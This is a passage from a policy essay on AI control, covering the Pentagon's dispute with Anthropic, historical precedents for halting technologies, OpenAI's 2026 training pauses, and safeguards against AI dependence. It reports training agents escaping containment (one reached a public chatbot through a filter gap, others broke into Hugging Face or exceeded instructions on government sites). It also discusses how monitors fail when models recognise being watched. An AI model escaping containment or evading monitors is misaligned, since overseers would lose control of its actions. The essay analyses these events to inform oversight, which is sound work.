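A tampered model would affect only the work that the department gave it, and comparing its answers with those of the other models might expose the tampering. The chance that every supplier withdraws could also be much higher than this calculation suggests, because the suppliers' employees may object to the same things. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

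### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism of the government, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. The evidence included an email Michael sent to Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, in which he wrote of their contract talks, "I think we are very close here."

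The government had also labelled Anthropic under a separate law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges to that designation went to the federal appeals court in Washington. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court ruled 2-1 for the government on 25 September. The majority held that keeping Claude in the department's systems "presented a statutorily covered national-security risk", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At a hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority had suggested that AI's unpredictability might justify the decision. "This is a fundamental black box," one said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If unpredictability is enough to justify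 exclusion, the department could exclude almost any AI supplier.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the request was still pending in November. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Even if Anthropic wins, the department does not have to take Claude back, because Lin's ruling confirms that the department may choose its AI supplier.

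### Three kinds of control

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions, while Anthropic said it was only declining to sell its product for two purposes. They were arguing about different kinds of control, the military's over its own decisions and a company's over what it sells its product for, and the public has an interest in both.

| Who | What they could do | What limited them |
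|---|---|---|
| The state, over its tools | Change suppliers, or refuse any contract with restrictions | Claude's place in existing systems, security reviews and a war in progress |
| Anthropic, over its model | Decide how to train Claude, set terms of use, and withhold new versions | No access to Claude once the department had installed it, and the threat of punishment |
| The public, over both | Elect the politicians who write the law, bring lawsuits, and protest | Secrecy, and laws that do not anticipate AI |

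The state kept most of its control. When Anthropic refused to change its terms, the Pentagon found other suppliers. Anthropic lost a customer and its say over what the armed forces do with AI, but kept control of its own model. That is a reasonable outcome for a private company, because few people would want a chief executive to decide which military operations may go ahead, however good their judgement.

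"All lawful uses" protects people only as far as the law does. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), critics point out that the Pentagon can already collect large amounts of personal information, from social media posts to gun permits, and that AI could make far more use of it. According to *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk*, the department wanted to analyse location and web data that companies sell about Americans. The military may buy and combine such data even though it may not spy on citizens. Before AI, a shortage of analysts limited what the military could learn about millions of people. If AI removes that limit, the same law permits much more surveillance, although Congress has never voted for it.

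On 27 February, within hours of the Pentagon announcing it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to a contract with the "all lawful purposes" wording but kept its own safeguards. Amodei dismissed these safeguards as "safety theater" in a message to his staff. He was criticising a competitor, and the public cannot easily check who is right.

The government also bypassed one of Congress's checks on its decision. The law behind the designation challenged in California requires the defence secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Lin found that Hegseth's six letters to the committees did not include this information. She also thought that punishing Anthropic could discourage other experts from speaking about the risks of AI, which would leave voters less informed.

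### Did dependence take control away?

On the first test question, nothing in the court's findings suggests that Claude disobeyed military users. The nearest example comes from a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which found in 2025 that the ordinary commercial version refused some requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The department's dispute was over Anthropic's contract, and a perfectly obedient model would not have settled it. The agent-centred account therefore explains very little here, except why the idea of a tampered model frightened the government.

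The second question is whether those in charge would have corrected course without rivals, sunk investment or dependent users. They did correct course, and dependence only delayed them. If troops had not been relying on Claude in Iran, the department could probably have switched it off as quickly as the Treasury did. Instead, the department had to keep at least some of a product that its leaders had called a danger to the country for about seven months, which was a real but partial and temporary loss of control.

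Competition between AI companies worked against technological momentum here, because it gave the Pentagon other suppliers whose models were similar enough to do much the same work. Competition between armed forces has the opposite effect in Dafoe's mechanism, where each adopts AI because its rivals might. The case also differs from lock-in, in which each user stays with a technology because the others do.

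### Leaving a supplier and leaving AI

The ease of changing suppliers may hide a deeper dependence on AI itself. Michael concluded from the dispute that the Pentagon should have "multiple models" so that it never again relies on one. This makes it easier to leave any particular company, but it does not preserve the ability to work without AI. One official told Vincent that staff must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in, partly so that they learn to use it. There appears to be no similar rule to ensure that they can still do the work by hand.

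The department's dependence on AI as such is still largely a forecast. Another official warned against overselling its progress with AI, and its staff have used these models for only a few years, so most of them presumably remember how to work without one. But a test that replaces one model with another will not detect this dependence if it develops, because the test never requires anyone to work without AI.

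Having several suppliers also helps only while their models are about equally good. In April 2026, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, senior White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for cybersecurity. The California court cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to use Mythos. If one company gets far enough ahead, a government may find it hard to avoid using its models, even after publicly condemning the company.

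The department could track both kinds of dependence by recording, for each important task, how long it would take to move the task to another company's model and how long it would take to do it adequately with no model. Suppose that over ten years the first time falls from seven months to a week, while the second rises from a week to five years. The department would then have more control over its suppliers than in 2026, but much less over whether to use AI.

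## Attempts to stop: supersonic airliners in 1971 and frontier AI in 2026

The Pentagon replaced Claude with other companies' models. It is harder to stop developing a technology altogether, especially when foreign rivals are developing it too. The United States managed this in 1971, when Congress cancelled the country's supersonic airliner.

### The American supersonic transport

President John F. Kennedy announced the supersonic transport (SST) on 5 June 1963. Britain and France had already agreed to build Concorde, and the airline Pan American had just taken options on six. Kennedy offered up to $750 million of public money. Boeing later won the contract for the aircraft, and General Electric won the one for its engines. The plane would carry about 250 passengers at 2.7 times the speed of sound, and 26 airlines reserved 122 of them.

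Supporters argued that without the SST, airlines everywhere would buy foreign planes, and the United States would lose exports and thousands of jobs. The Soviet Union also had a supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, which first flew on the last day of 1968. President Richard Nixon appointed a committee to review the programme in 1969, and went ahead with it despite the committee's mostly unfavourable findings.

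Many opponents objected first to the noise. In 1964 the government had flown supersonic jets over Oklahoma City to see how people would react. After 1,253 sonic booms in six months, about a quarter of residents said they could never learn to live with them. If the noise meant airlines could fly at full speed only over the oceans, they would need far fewer planes. Economists who usually disagreed, including Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, opposed the subsidy. In March 1971 the physicist James McDonald told Congress that the exhaust might damage the ozone layer and cause skin cancer.

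In December 1970 the Senate voted 52 to 41 to remove the $290 million that Nixon wanted for the supersonic airliner that year, but a compromise kept the programme going until the end of March. On 18 March 1971 the House voted 215 to 204 to end it, and six days later the Senate agreed by 51 to 46. The government had spent about $860 million, and closing the programme brought the total to roughly $1 billion.

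In May the House reversed its decision and voted, by a margin of four, to revive the SST. But the contractors had begun to break up their teams, and Boeing's chairman said that starting again would cost at least $500 million more. The Senate rejected the revival by 58 to 37. A skilled team had helped keep the programme alive for years, but once that team began to disperse, the programme was harder to revive because it still needed their skills.

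Boeing had the skills, machinery and organisation that Hughes listed as sources of momentum, but almost nobody outside the SST programme depended on it. No passenger had flown on an SST. Airlines had only reserved the planes, and they could buy the new Boeing 747, which entered service in January 1970 and carried more people for less money than an SST would. Congress, the programme's main funder, also had to vote every year on whether to continue it.

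Britain had much the same technology but could not withdraw from its project. In 1964 a new Labour government wanted to leave Concorde, but the treaty with France had no exit clause, and ministers feared that France would sue. The two countries went on to spend well over £1 billion developing an aircraft that only their own national airlines put into regular service. The Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months. Congress could not have known in 1971 how these projects would turn out, but it was risking little, because a country that fell behind in supersonic airliners would lose some exports rather than a war.

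Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were harder to give up, because hundreds of millions of refrigerators and air conditioners already contained them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, which producers disputed for years. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve production, and in 1992 they agreed to end it in rich countries by 1996. DuPont and other producers could sell substitutes to the same customers, who could keep their old machines until they wore out. The treaty also restricted trade with non-members, so no country could gain much by refusing to join. A technology with millions of users can therefore be withdrawn if those users have something else to use and rival producers have to stop too.

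### What would count against momentum

Since one can use momentum to explain either outcome, a fair test of it on AI has to name the evidence against it first. Four developments would count:

1. A developer gives up something valuable, such as an early release, while its rivals carry on.
2. It stays stopped until it has the safety evidence it asked for, even if this takes much longer than planned.
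3. Rivals accept a limit that binds all of them and that outsiders can check.
4. Investors cut their spending on chips and data centres because of the warnings.

The opposite results would support the momentum explanation, though not conclusively. Developers may continue because they sincerely believe the work is safe enough or worth the risk. They would then be choosing to continue, and might do so even without rivals or investors.

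### A letter and a broken promise

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and more than 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if this ever became necessary, but did not call for a slowdown yet. OpenAI supported the letter as a company, in a statement that placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future" (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

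Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026. It argued in its revised policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, this "could result in a world that is less safe" (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). This is the clearest evidence that competition weakened a commitment to stop, because Anthropic gave competition as its reason in writing, months before the July attack.

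OpenAI had made a similar promise in its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, which committed it to pausing development if a model's abilities reached the "critical" level (Fortune, 2026). It had to act on that promise that summer. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

### OpenAI's pause in August

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had stopped for two weeks all reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many experiments with Astra that did not yet meet new security rules.

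These measures were expensive. OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model required about 20 percent as much computing power as running it. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public. OpenAI accepted a delay that its closest rival had refused, which is the first of the four developments that would count as evidence against technological momentum.

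The decision was easier than it looks, because OpenAI had just suffered the most embarrassing accident in its industry and needed to reassure customers and politicians. OpenAI also stopped only part of its work. Its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters that he felt great urgency to advance AI and to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI" (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). In November OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra, already a second version of the model it had held back in August.

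### A second pause in September

On 20 September, an agent was learning to search the web using a stored copy, with no access to the live internet. It found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. This was a great improvement on July, when agents had broken into Hugging Face without OpenAI noticing.

OpenAI stopped that training run. On 25 September it also paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it would resume once it had checked that the gap was closed and attacked its own defences to look for other gaps. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again. The company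 had also been reviewing incidents in which its agents went beyond their instructions on government websites.

The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the new protections, which include training with no live internet access and a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any large reinforcement learning run.

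The conditions for resuming mostly concerned containment, so engineers could meet them in days. OpenAI had to show that an agent could no longer get out, which is much easier than showing that it would not try. The run in which the agent escaped had already been penalising such behaviour. OpenAI decided not to restart that run and planned a new one with more alignment training, without waiting to solve the underlying problem. It also judged for itself whether it had met the conditions. The September pause therefore counts only partly as the second development, a stop that lasts until the evidence arrives.

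ChatGPT and the service that OpenAI sells to other companies kept running throughout. People who rely on today's AI lose nothing immediately when a developer stops training the next model. Their dependence would make existing AI hard to withdraw, as with refrigerators full of CFCs, but it does not explain why pauses in development are short. The explanation lies with investors, competitors and governments.

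### Rivals agree in public, and customers sue

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed the idea within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the general direction.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for pacing AI development. AI was now speeding up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one in July could be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then try to reach an understanding with China. Anthropic immediately committed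 to the first step. The second needed government help because some forms of coordination were "legally challenging".

Six days later, a group of chatbot subscribers illustrated his point by suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less, because customers then pay more or get a worse product. The subscribers would have to prove an agreement existed, and several executives praising the same essay is weak evidence of one. But even a weak suit gives company lawyers a reason to stop their companies from discussing the pace of AI development with rivals.

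Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman thought safety work need not wait for one. Altman was right about measures a company can take alone, such as isolating its training runs. But under an agreement to delay the next model, each company would give up revenue on the understanding that the others would too. The Montreal Protocol solved this problem for CFCs because governments made the agreement and companies had to follow the resulting laws.

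The US government chose a much weaker measure. On 29 September the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise to police themselves. In early December the White House said that six of them would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). If the auditors get real access, outsiders will be able to check more than they could in July. But the accord does not limit how fast companies may develop AI, and any company can leave it.

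President Donald Trump had ruled out anything stronger a few days before the accord. He had just agreed with Xi Jinping, China's president, to share information about AI dangers. But he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", Condon reports, because it was ahead of China and intended to stay there. In 1971 Congress heard a similar argument about Concorde and rejected it. The argument is more persuasive for AI because AI has military uses, so a country that falls behind could lose more than exports.

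### A waiting period of 14 days

By the end of November there was still no new federal law. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how quickly AI can improve itself, and a government role in the overall pace. The government would be able to block a company from training or releasing a model. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor.

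The effect of such a wait depends on how much the new model helps. Suppose a company needs 180 days to build a successor with its old model, and the new one would let it work twice as fast. With no waiting period the job takes 90 days. If the company has to use the old model for the first w days, the total is

w + (180 − w) / 2 = 90 + w/2 days.

A wait of 60 to 90 days would therefore lengthen the work from 90 days to between 120 and 135 days, an increase of a third to a half. A 14-day wait would add only a week, or about 8 percent.

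Anthropic adopted the 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between this period and Amodei's recommendation to pressure on AI companies from investors and competitors. Amodei said that the period might grow, and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It used some of the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Unlike OpenAI's pauses, this delay did not follow a particular accident.

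The company's shares rose about 8 percent, to almost $99, on the morning of the announcement, so investors did not obviously punish it. It had first sold shares to the public earlier that month, at $83 each. Share prices move for many reasons, so one morning proves little, but a company that blames its shareholders for keeping a delay short should at least have to show that they objected to a longer one.

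David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies write to suit themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, while businesses with many small, specialised models cannot. For example, a company with $50 billion in revenue could easily pay $20 million a year for compliance, but a firm with $10 million in revenue could not.

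Congress could answer much of this objection by applying the rules only to the most capable models. It would also have to decide how to treat models that anyone can download and alter, since even small models can be dangerous if users remove the protections. Sacks's suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic would gain if it were harder for new competitors to enter the market. But the plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training, which would be a strange request from a company that only wanted to protect its profits.

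Others object to any slowdown that leaves China free to continue. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, has its own interest in whether a slowdown happens. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Amodei have disagreed all year about China and about models that anyone can download.

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes competition between companies as a source of progress and a protection against concentrated power. But Altman and Brockman also warned, as quoted by VandeHei and Allen, that even a perfectly aligned AI far beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control". Their warning comes close to answering yes to question (a), even though OpenAI's own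 accidents were agent-centred.

### How much people have committed

Nvidia's data-centre customers now spend about as much every week as the entire SST programme cost, which was about $8 billion in today's money. On 17 November Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, and about 93 percent of it came from data centres (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026). That is roughly $108 billion in three months, or $8.3 billion a week. Total spending on data centres is higher, because it includes buildings, electricity and other companies' chips.

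More than a billion people use AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026).

| | American SST, 1971 | CFCs, 1987 | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed users | None | Owners of hundreds of millions of machines | More than a billion people |
| Funders | Mainly the US government, by annual vote | Chemical companies and their customers | Technology companies, lenders, shareholders and paying users |
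| Substitutes | Ordinary jets, including the 747 | Incomplete at first, but the same companies could develop them | Existing models, if only new training stops; people and older software, if AI itself does |
| Rivals | Concorde and the Tu-144, with little military importance | Other producers, under the same treaty | American and Chinese developers, with no binding limit |

AI is harder to stop than the SST in every row of the table, and no single vote could remove its funding. The comparison with CFCs is more encouraging, because that industry had a huge number of users and still changed. But its customers wanted refrigeration and did not much care which gas provided it. A new AI model's greater capability is both what makes it dangerous and what its customers pay for, so there is no obvious substitute that keeps the benefit and removes the risk.

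Nvidia's sales doubled in a quarter that ran roughly from August to October, which covers both of OpenAI's pauses and the September call for a slowdown. This is weak evidence that investors ignored the warnings, since buyers order chips well in advance. If orders are still growing just as fast in the second half of 2027, advance ordering will be a much less plausible explanation.

### How strong is the momentum?

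The first of the four developments has happened. OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work while Anthropic carried on, and Anthropic later delayed its next model although no accident had forced it to. Competition therefore does not make it impossible for a company to stop. The second has happened only in part, because OpenAI set conditions but met them within days and judged for itself whether it had met them. The third and fourth have not happened.

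Amodei wrote in September that slowing down could greatly reduce the danger if it gained "even an extra year or two". By comparison, OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 20 days in total, and Anthropic's delay is at least 42 days. If progress at each company had been delayed for that full time, OpenAI would have gained about 5.5 percent of a year and Anthropic about 12 percent. The real gain was probably smaller, since both companies continued other research.

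The systemic account explains this pattern better than the simple claim that nobody can stop. A company can bear a few weeks' delay, especially after an accident, but a longer delay costs it more as rivals release new models and customers begin to leave. In Arthur's model, the subsidy needed to switch technologies grows in a similar way.

The evidence on question (b) is less one-sided than the companies' statements suggest. Executives have a reason to blame rivals for decisions they might have made anyway. Amodei calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first depends on rivals. If he sincerely holds the other two, he would keep developing AI without competitors, though presumably more slowly. Competition seems to explain the 14 days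 better than it explains the decision to build AI at all.

The next few months will be a better test of strong momentum than the last few. Anthropic has to decide in January whether it is ready to train its next model, and the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both houses, could turn some of the voluntary promises into law. If Anthropic keeps waiting for its own safety evidence while OpenAI and Google release stronger models, or if Congress passes a limit that binds all three, the case for strong momentum will be much weaker. The case will be stronger if training starts on the planned date with many of the same problems unsolved, particularly if Anthropic again cites its rivals' actions.

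## What each account recommends, and where the recommendations conflict

A pause in AI development helps only if people use the time well. Someone who mainly fears misaligned AI would use it to make models safer and easier to stop, while someone who mainly fears dependence would use it to make sure that hospitals, banks and power grids could operate without AI. Most of the measures they would choose are compatible, but a few conflict.

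### Keeping AI systems within limits

Agent-centred measures try to break the chain that leads from an unintended goal to power that people cannot take back.

| Measure | Purpose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Give the model the goals its developer intended | Nobody can yet read a model's goals directly |
| Testing before release | Find dangerous behaviour while few people use the model | Models often recognise tests |
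| Containment | Limit the files, tools and networks the model can reach | One gap can be enough, and a contained model is less useful |
| Monitoring | Notice misbehaviour in time to act | Someone, or another AI, has to check an enormous number of actions |
| Authority to halt | End a run when something goes wrong | Stopping may harm people who rely on the system |

In November 2026 OpenAI described how it combines these measures. It divides a model's life into research, use by its own staff, and public release, and the model must pass a safety review before entering each new stage. The emphasis changes along the way, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞. During research OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment training alone can prevent harm yet. Once staff use the model for ordinary work, it can reach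 the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Isolation then protects less, so OpenAI has to rely more on alignment and monitoring. Before releasing its most capable models, OpenAI adds tests by outsiders.

The layers should back each other up, but this depends on their failing for different reasons. Suppose there are four, and each misses one dangerous action in ten. If they fail independently, one dangerous action in 10,000 gets past all of them. If a single ability, such as recognising when someone is watching, makes three of them miss the same actions, the figure rises to 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 100.

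OpenAI has also made stopping the default when its staff are unsure. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company's central stop system covers every job in which its research models produce output, and halts the models if it breaks down itself. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that, under rules from August, a process that triggers an alert must stop unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

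OpenAI hopes the safety documents it wants for large training runs will one day match the safety cases, or structured arguments about risk, used in aviation and nuclear power. But it admits these will be hard to make as rigorous for AI, because models become more complex in new ways at each level of ability. Even a perfect safety case for a model would not show whether a hospital that used the model could still treat patients without it.

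### Keeping the ability to change course

Systemic measures start from the services people want to keep. Chin and colleagues argue that people might keep control of what they care about even without direct control of AI. For example, a hospital whose diagnostic AI goes wrong has lost control of the AI, but it still controls its patients' care if the doctors can work without the AI.

The simplest measure is to set conditions early. When a city first buys software to run its traffic lights, several companies want the contract, so the city can insist on owning its data and on the right to end the contract. Ten years later, there may be no other supplier, which would make those conditions harder to get.

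Buying from several suppliers also helps, but less so if they all rely on the same thing. Bellanca (2026), in *When Frontiers Do Not Convert*, points out that many sellers in a market can all depend on one closed standard. He proposes measuring openness as 1 minus the sum of s × c over all components, such as cloud platforms, where s is the share of the work that passes through a component and c is how closed that component is, from 0 to 1.

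Suppose that 60 percent of a country's AI services run on a foreign platform that scores 0.8, and the country's own laws cannot lower that score. Even if everything else were completely open, the total could not exceed

1 − (0.6 × 0.8) = 0.52.

Three more AI companies that used the same platform would leave this figure unchanged.

Bellanca multiplies openness by the capacity to correct mistakes, so if either is zero, the other is useless. The formula is a modelling choice, and nobody has used it to score a real government, but the distinction between openness and the capacity to correct mistakes is important. Robodebt's compliance officers had plenty of information about false debts but lacked the authority to act on it.

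Human decision rights reserve certain choices for people, such as refusing someone a benefit or firing a weapon. These rights mean little without enough time to use them. An official who has to approve 960 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day gets 30 seconds for each. Allowing ten minutes for each would take 20 officials, which means paying 19 more salaries.

*Gradual Disempowerment* contains the most ambitious proposals, because Kulveit and colleagues worry about whole economies and states. They want governments to measure AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, and to track how much AI systems spend without supervision. They suggest restricting what AI systems may own and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation in important industries. They would also strengthen people's influence directly, through faster democratic processes, better forecasting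 tools, and AI delegates that bargain for people in negotiations too fast for humans to follow.

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and a country that keeps to the rule may fall behind one that doesn't. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state shares out AI profits, it gives citizens an income but also gains power over them. If it protects them from harmful AI-made culture, officials end up deciding what people may read. Giving voters more direct power would help limit officials' power, but would also help anyone who could manipulate the voters.

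AI delegates illustrate the difficulty. A loyal delegate could win its owner a better deal, but an owner who can't negotiate without one has become more dependent on AI. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has yet offered a compelling picture of how people could keep real influence over a society that uses very capable AI. They want much more research on what such a society would look like.

### The Collingridge dilemma

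Systemic measures are usually easiest to adopt at the start, before anyone knows which ones will matter. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission on motor cars, early in the twentieth century, which thought the worst problem cars caused was dust from untarred roads.

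Hughes and Arthur explain the second half of the dilemma, that technologies become harder to change over time. People who call for early action tend to forget the first half, that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on. A government that wrote a thorough AI law in 2015 might have covered self-driving cars in detail without mentioning agents that break into other companies' computers.

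Collingridge recommended relying less on predicting harm and favouring choices that people could reverse. He preferred technologies whose faults show up quickly and cost little to fix. Exit plans and manual fallback follow this advice, because they are useful whether the AI misbehaves, the supplier goes bankrupt or the public changes its mind.

Releasing a model in stages also eases the dilemma, since the developer can learn how the model behaves while only its own staff rely on it. But this works better for misalignment than for dependence, because a few months of internal use may reveal that a model is deceptive but will not show what happens to a profession that has used it for twenty years.

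People have to pay every year to keep choices reversible, perhaps to guard against a danger that never occurs. Reversibility also helps only if someone notices a fault, which a deceptive model might prevent.

### A European law that requires exit plans

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, already requires banks, insurers and most other financial companies to plan how they would leave their technology suppliers.

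A company that uses an outside technology service to support a critical or important function must have a plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting its business, breaking financial rules or harming its customers. It must write the plan down, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. It must also identify alternatives and work out how to move its data to another supplier or bring the work in-house. The contract must include a transition period during which the old supplier keeps the service running. Before signing, the company must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace.

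These rules apply to AI when a company buys it as a technology service, and they address several of the warning signs in the systemic account. Since every bank in the EU must follow them, a careful bank also has less reason to fear that a careless one will undercut it.

Exit plans that would each work alone may fail when many firms use them at once. Suppose 50 banks share a supplier and all name the same backup, which has room for three new customers. Each plan is reasonable on its own, but most would be useless if the shared supplier failed. DORA partly allows for this by letting European authorities oversee the suppliers that matter most to the whole industry.

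A bank could satisfy the rules by switching from one company's AI to another's and still depend on AI, as with the Pentagon's replacement of Claude.

### Do people lose skills when AI does the work?

Colonoscopy provides some of the best evidence, because doctors do the same task many times and hospitals record the results. Doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark anything suspicious in the video. Hospitals judge doctors partly by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

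In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had begun using this kind of AI. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, they compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors performed these 1,443 examinations. The share of patients in whom they found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of about a fifth.

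The Polish study did not assign examinations at random, so the patients in the second period may have differed from those in the first, or something else may have changed with the season. It also covered only one country and a short time.

A Norwegian trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, so the table's rates can be compared within each row but not between the two countries.

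| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | Not part of the comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last columns in either Norwegian group. The AI also didn't teach the doctors anything lasting, which the researchers had hoped it would.

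The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Norwegian trial was small, and some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase; one did only 14. Its results for experienced doctors are consistent with a fall of several percentage points. The Norwegian doctors also went back to working entirely without AI, which may have restored their concentration, while the Polish centres still used AI routinely. Together, the studies suggest that a loss of skill is possible but not inevitable, and that any loss over a few months may be reversible.

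Neither study followed anyone for ten years or looked at doctors who had never worked without AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later did better than those who trained without it. They studied only six doctors, so the evidence is weak, but it is a reason not to assume that learning with AI is always harmful.

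*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites an American survey in which 70 percent of nurses and 77 percent of physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. The survey doesn't show whether skills have declined, but the fear may make professionals more willing to practise.

Programmers provide evidence of a different problem, unwillingness to work without AI. In August 2025, METR (2026) began an experiment in which 57 experienced developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they left some tasks off their lists because they did not want to do them without AI. One completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI, and another compared working without it to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber.

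METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. The developers could presumably still write code by hand, but a manual fallback works only if people are willing to use it, and their reluctance set in when these tools had been common for only a year or two. The reluctance also kept METR from getting a reliable estimate of how much AI speeds up work. Researchers who want to measure dependence should probably start before too many people refuse to take part.

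### When losing a skill does not matter

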